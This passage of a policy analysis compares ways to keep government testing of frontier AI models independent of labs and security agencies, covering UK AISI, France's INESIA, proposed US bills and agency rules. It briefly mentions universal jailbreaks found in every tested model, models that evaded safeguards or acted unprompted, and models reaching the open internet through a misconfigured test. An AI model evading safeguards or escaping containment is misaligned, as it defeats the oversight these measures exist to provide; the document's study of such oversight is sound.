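UK AISI has far more money and staff than CAISI, so it can do much of its technical work itself. Neither institute can make a lab hand over a model, but Transformer finds that UK AISI has more influence inside its government than CAISI has in its own, partly because it contributes to regulatory regimes and works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

The National Cyber Security Centre is the defensive arm of GCHQ, which also breaks into foreign networks. UK AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, and the NSA's British counterparts have reportedly said they have access to Mythos through the institute. Britain therefore gets classified expertise, but no visible barrier separates a model supplied for testing from an agency that might want to use it. However, GCHQ, unlike the NSA's director, has no public role in deciding which models count as dangerous.

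The institute's best protection against the labs is that it regularly publishes its findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models and reported universal jailbreaks for every system tested. The labs kept supplying models even though this was unwelcome news for them.

The British government also wants to use the labs' products. In February 2025, on the day it renamed the institute, it announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using Claude in public services. A memorandum with OpenAI followed in July. It covered possible uses in justice, defense and security, and expanded the company's sharing of technical information with UK AISI. Neither document commits the government to buy anything, and there is no public evidence that either affected a test. But a minister who has just announced a partnership with a lab has a reason to hope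 that the institute's next report on that lab will be mild. Separate documents for testing and product use, signed by different officials, would reduce that temptation with almost no drawback.

No statute protects UK AISI's director, budget or reports. It depends on its reputation and on ministers' restraint.

### France's defense secretariat and Mistral

France put its AI tester closer to the security services, at least formally. In January 2025 the government created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. It is a partnership of existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. It is steered by the General Secretariat for Defense and National Security, which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises.

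Despite its military-sounding name, the secretariat coordinates security policy across ministries and is separate from the armed forces ministry, which buys the military's AI. ANSSI, which belongs to the secretariat, defends networks and leaves attacks to the intelligence services and the armed forces. If its specialists found that a model was very good at hacking, their agency would have no offensive operation to use it in. France therefore shows that a government can have cyber testers who hold security clearances but have no offensive mission, unlike testers at the NSA.

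In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the country's leading AI company. It gives the forces and several related public bodies access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry's own AI agency manages the agreement, so different bodies manage testing and buying.

In France, the main risk to independent testing is commercial. The enterprise directorate exists to help French companies grow, and the state investment bank, Bpifrance, has invested in Mistral. A harsh evaluation of Mistral would reflect badly on both a military supplier and the state's investment. In the United States, competitors benefit from a lab's bad result and will draw attention to it, but Mistral has no French rival of similar standing. If INESIA published a serious fault in a Mistral model that the armed forces were using, that would be strong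 evidence that the separation between testing and buying works.

### Research centers as outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists presented its October 2026 plan as a fix for Executive Order 14409. The Federation objected that no outside expert can catch an error when the NSA applies a benchmark it helped set. Under the plan, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are nonprofit or university bodies that do long-term research for a government agency under contract.

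The plan names four candidate assessors: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All have done AI or cybersecurity work and already have secure facilities. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from the labs they would assess. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the program that checks cloud services before agencies use them. The plan improves on FedRAMP in one way, because under FedRAMP the cloud company hires the assessor.

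These centers would be more independent of the labs than of the Pentagon, because they all depend on defense sponsors. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' center, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which also oversees the military's AI buyers, sponsors the Software Engineering Institute. Assessors who told the NSA that its threshold was wrong would contradict an agency that their center, or a related center, relies on for work. They might well do it anyway, since engineers often tell clients that a design is faulty, and a written second opinion would leave a record for the congressional intelligence committees. But the arrangement is better suited to catching honest mistakes than to restraining an agency that wants a particular answer.

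A different sponsor would help keep testing independent. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a new center under the Commerce Department that would advance the science of AI and reduce its security risks. The center would also promote the adoption of American AI products abroad, so it would have the same conflict as Commerce between testing an industry's products and helping to sell them.

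In the other half of the October plan, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on what an organization does. If the rule admitted any electric utility serving more than a million people, for example, an administration would find it hard to leave out one whose owner had criticized the president. Such criteria would be easy to write, but they would not limit what the government does with its own copy.

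The federation considers the cost of assessors manageable because the centers already have contracts, staff and buildings. But the order relies on existing appropriations, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so the money would have to come from other work. Time could be scarcer than money, since an assessor who needed ten days would use a third of the order's 30-day review.

### A statute for CAISI

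The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write CAISI into law as part of NIST and rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would keep making voluntary agreements with labs and running classified and unclassified tests. It would have to consult the defense secretary and the intelligence agencies, and it would have no regulatory power.

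The June text would give the center more influence within the government. The White House would have to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Those rights would have made it harder for officials to sideline the director when they restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have neither a fixed term nor protection from dismissal, so a future White House could again remove a director after four days.

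The text also restricts how officials may use information that a lab supplies. The center could not publish it without the lab's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the lab's related activities. The text sets no similar limit on military or intelligence use, so it would not stop the NSA from using the same information to plan an operation. The drafters evidently thought that labs feared regulation most. Congress could add a clause that limits use of the information, and of any model supplied with it, to evaluation and repair.

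The director would still be allowed, but not required, to release an evaluation, so the White House could ask for silence as it did in 2026. The consent rule probably does not cover a score the center measured itself, because the lab did not provide it, but a lab could argue that the score reveals something about a model it did provide. Requiring the director to publish a short unclassified summary of each completed test would settle both points.

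The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, at least double the 2026 appropriation, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment raising it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right amount. According to Transformer, a House rule also held the bill to a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriators. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on technical experts hired outside normal civil-service rules, which the June text sets at 15.

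The law would expire five years after enactment. Opponents would then need only to let it lapse, which is much easier than repealing it.

### Licensed private auditors

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would require large labs to hire "independent verification organizations", private auditors certified by CAISI that would report to the agency, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft would give CAISI $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2029, according to FedScoop. Most Democrats did not support the draft because it would also override many state AI laws, so the sponsors began to pursue its parts separately.

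The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, also calls for licensed auditors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the bill as drawn from the draft. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the auditors. The strictest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed auditor to assess whether it was keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The auditor could see unredacted records and question staff, and would report at least every six months.

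Several provisions would make it hard for a lab to soften a finding:

- The auditor sends each report to the under secretary and the lab at the same time.
- The lab has 30 days to publish a redacted version and must explain what it removed.
- Officials who think a redaction is too broad can ask the under secretary to review it.
- State attorneys general can choose to receive the reports and can sue a lab that breaks the rules, so an administration friendly to the lab could not easily bury a bad result.

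However, the lab would choose its auditor from the licensed pool and presumably pay for the audit. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to soften criticism, as does a CAISI tester who wants access to the lab's next model, but the auditor also has a fee at stake. The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules for these auditors to later regulations. It also shields them from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protection removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful. GAO would report every year on whether the auditors were independent.

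Khan (2026), examining a similar blueprint from OpenAI in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, doubts that the country needs a private auditing industry. With only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a market built from scratch. The government already has the intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, though Khan concedes that sharing them with evaluators would require clearances and agreements that do not yet exist in usable form. Khan also warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is open to influence from whichever party knows the technology best. Public rulemaking, with comments and published reasons, gives some protection, and the FRONTIER Act would use it.

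Khan's argument is persuasive about pressure from labs but weaker on pressure from the executive branch, because the existing government-run assessor lost two directors and its freedom to publish in 2026. The White House could not dismiss a private auditor, although the under secretary could revoke its license.

The auditors would make little difference to military use. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so an auditor would have no duty to examine what the Pentagon lawfully does with a model. A lab could also postpone its public report on a model deployed confidentially for national-security reasons if it sent the report to the under secretary. An intelligence agency could then have a new model for months before the public learned of its risks. The auditing provisions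 also do not provide clearances or classified threat information, so auditors would still need the Energy Department's help to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons.

The bill does more to restrain sudden orders like the one that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The lab could demand a hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a model because of such a risk. An administration could still cite another reason, such as the danger that foreign military-intelligence agencies would use the model, as Lutnick did in June.

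Labs could easily afford the audits. If one cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), that would be about 0.3% of the $3.3 billion the smallest covered developer spends on AI annually. Finding enough capable auditors with no ties to the labs would be harder.

### Moving CAISI to another department

The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study whether to move the center within the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency there. The act does not propose moving the center to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon, options that some House members have discussed.

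The Energy Department has the strongest claim to take over testing from Commerce. It has secure laboratories, a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the nuclear expertise that Anthropic drew on for its classifier. But it also builds nuclear weapons, so the move would replace Commerce's conflict of interest with a different one. The State Department could help with joint tests abroad but has little to offer on the tests themselves. The Pentagon has plenty of classified knowledge, but it also buys the AI companies' products.

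Any move would take months of reorganization and might drive away staff whom CAISI would struggle to replace. It would also leave the center under a cabinet secretary who answers to the president. An independent authority like the one the Brennan Center mentions, led by members with fixed terms, would be better protected, although presidents have disputed Congress's power to limit when they can fire such officials.

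### More reporting to the Pentagon

A bill from Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would give the Pentagon more information about the AI it buys without changing CAISI. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose their security practices, who can access their model weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted unprompted. They would also have to report thefts and similar incidents within 72 hours and serious model flaws within seven days, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

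The bill needs to define how a deal is valued for the $100 million threshold. If the value is the deal's ceiling, the 2025 contracts alone would bring all four labs under the bill. If it is the money committed, the roughly $2 million that the Pentagon set aside for each lab at signing would be too little to bring in any of them.

The reports required by the bill would help commanders who might otherwise rely on a model with a known flaw. But labs would be reporting flaws to a customer that had already tried to exclude one of them as a security risk, and they might describe a worrying behavior as mildly as the rules allowed. If CAISI, which doesn't buy the models, received the same reports, it could compare them with its own tests. The reporting duties would not restrict how the military uses the models.

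### Where the proposals stood at the end of 2026

| Proposal | Progress |
|---|---|
| Research centers as assessors, and criteria for trusted partners | Published October 9, 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2, since broken into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23, still in committee in early September |
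| Moving CAISI to another department | Informal discussions among House members |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposed in the Senate by early October |

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act's last recorded action was its referral to two committees in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One supporter, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, had wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill left unfinished.

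The annual defense authorization act is the most likely shortcut for passing these measures, because Congress passes one every year and members attach other measures to it. By mid-October, the 2027 version had passed the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On November 2, banks and utilities were still trying to add a cybersecurity law to it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The act would suit the Banks–Gillibrand bill, which concerns military contractors. It suits a charter for CAISI less well, because the committees that oversee the Pentagon would control the final text of a law meant to keep a civilian tester separate from the Pentagon.

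### What officials and labs can do without a law

The agreements between CAISI and the labs could limit the reuse of tested models now. Executive Order 14409 already provides for "use, and nondisclosure requirements" (quoted in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*), so officials only need to spell them out, preferably in public. A good clause would allow the model to be used only for evaluation and fixing flaws, name the people who may run it, and set a date for deleting every copy. An agency that wanted to use the model in operations would have to negotiate a separate contract.

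A lab could enforce such a clause on its own servers, but on a classified network an inspector general with the right clearance would have to check the logs. Intelligence officials would object that they might have to leave a powerful tool unused during a crisis. That is a real drawback, and a narrow emergency exception could reduce it, provided that someone outside the agency was told each time officials used the exception.

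Assigning different people to testing and procurement is easy in principle. CAISI could ask for specialists from the NSA's defensive side and keep the Pentagon's buying office out of test sessions. Each lab could use separate staff for testing and government sales. But few people have both a security clearance and the right skills. A more modest rule would bar anyone from testing a model and advising on its purchase in the same year.

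CAISI could also commit in advance to publishing an unclassified summary of every test, perhaps within 30 days of a model's release. The deadline matters more than the summary's length, because missing it would prompt questions from Congress and reporters.

Federal ethics rules already cover some job moves. For a year, officials generally have to stay out of matters involving a recent employer, unless their agency waives the rule. They also may not work on matters affecting a company they are negotiating with for a job. The law bars certain officials who handle contracts worth more than $10 million from taking pay from the contractor for a year, but CAISI testers award no contracts, so that ban probably doesn't apply to them. CAISI could publish its waivers and ask senior testers to accept a similar waiting period before joining a lab. A long wait would deter applicants whom the labs can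 pay far more, so six months to a year is probably the most CAISI could ask.

Finally, labs could give evaluators outside government as much access as they give CAISI and UK AISI. An evaluator with no defense sponsor could report a flaw that an official tester had missed or withheld. But labs choose these evaluators and can drop them, and the evaluators cannot check classified subjects. They also need to meet security standards, as Anthropic learned when an outside partner misconfigured tests and the company's models reached the open internet.

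### The designs compared

The ratings below are judgments, and they assume that each American design works as its supporters intend.

| Design | Limits military reuse? | Resists labs? | Resists the executive? | Keeps classified expertise? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No visible limit | Partly: it publishes, but needs their consent | Weakly: no statute | Yes | About $80–90 million a year |
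| INESIA | Partly: ANSSI has no offensive mission | Weakly, in Mistral's case | Weakly | Yes | Low, since it uses existing bodies |
| Defense-sponsored research centers | No | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Contract money and part of the 30-day review |
| Commerce-sponsored research center | Partly: its sponsor is civilian | Mostly | Weakly | Only with other agencies' help | A new institution |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | No | Partly | Partly: legal standing, but an unprotected director | Yes | $20 million a year |
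| Licensed private auditors | No | Partly: the labs choose them | Partly: states can enforce | No | Audit fees and a licensing office |
| CAISI in the Energy Department | Partly | No change | No | Yes | Months of disruption |
| CAISI in the Pentagon | No | No change | No | Yes | Disruption, and the loss of a civilian tester |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | No | Partly: reports are compulsory | No | Yes | Compliance work for contractors |
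| Agreements and agency rules | Yes, if an inspector checks the logs | Partly | Weakly: officials can drop them | Yes | Staff time and lost intelligence opportunities |

No design meets all four criteria. Most of the American proposals address who runs the tests or who sees the results, and hardly any address what happens to the model afterward. That problem is the easiest to fix, because a lab can insist on a reuse clause before it delivers its next model. After what happened to Anthropic, a single lab might hesitate to ask for one, so CAISI should put the same clause in every agreement.

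A clause in an agreement lasts only as long as officials want to keep it, which is the best reason for a statute. The AI Security and Innovation Act is the closest to passing of the bills that would strengthen CAISI. If Congress added a limit on operational use, a duty to publish summaries and a fixed term for the director, the bill would do more for independence than moving the center would, and none of these additions would cost much. Private auditors, whom the White House does not appoint, could then provide a further check, at least on the risks they can examine without a clearance.
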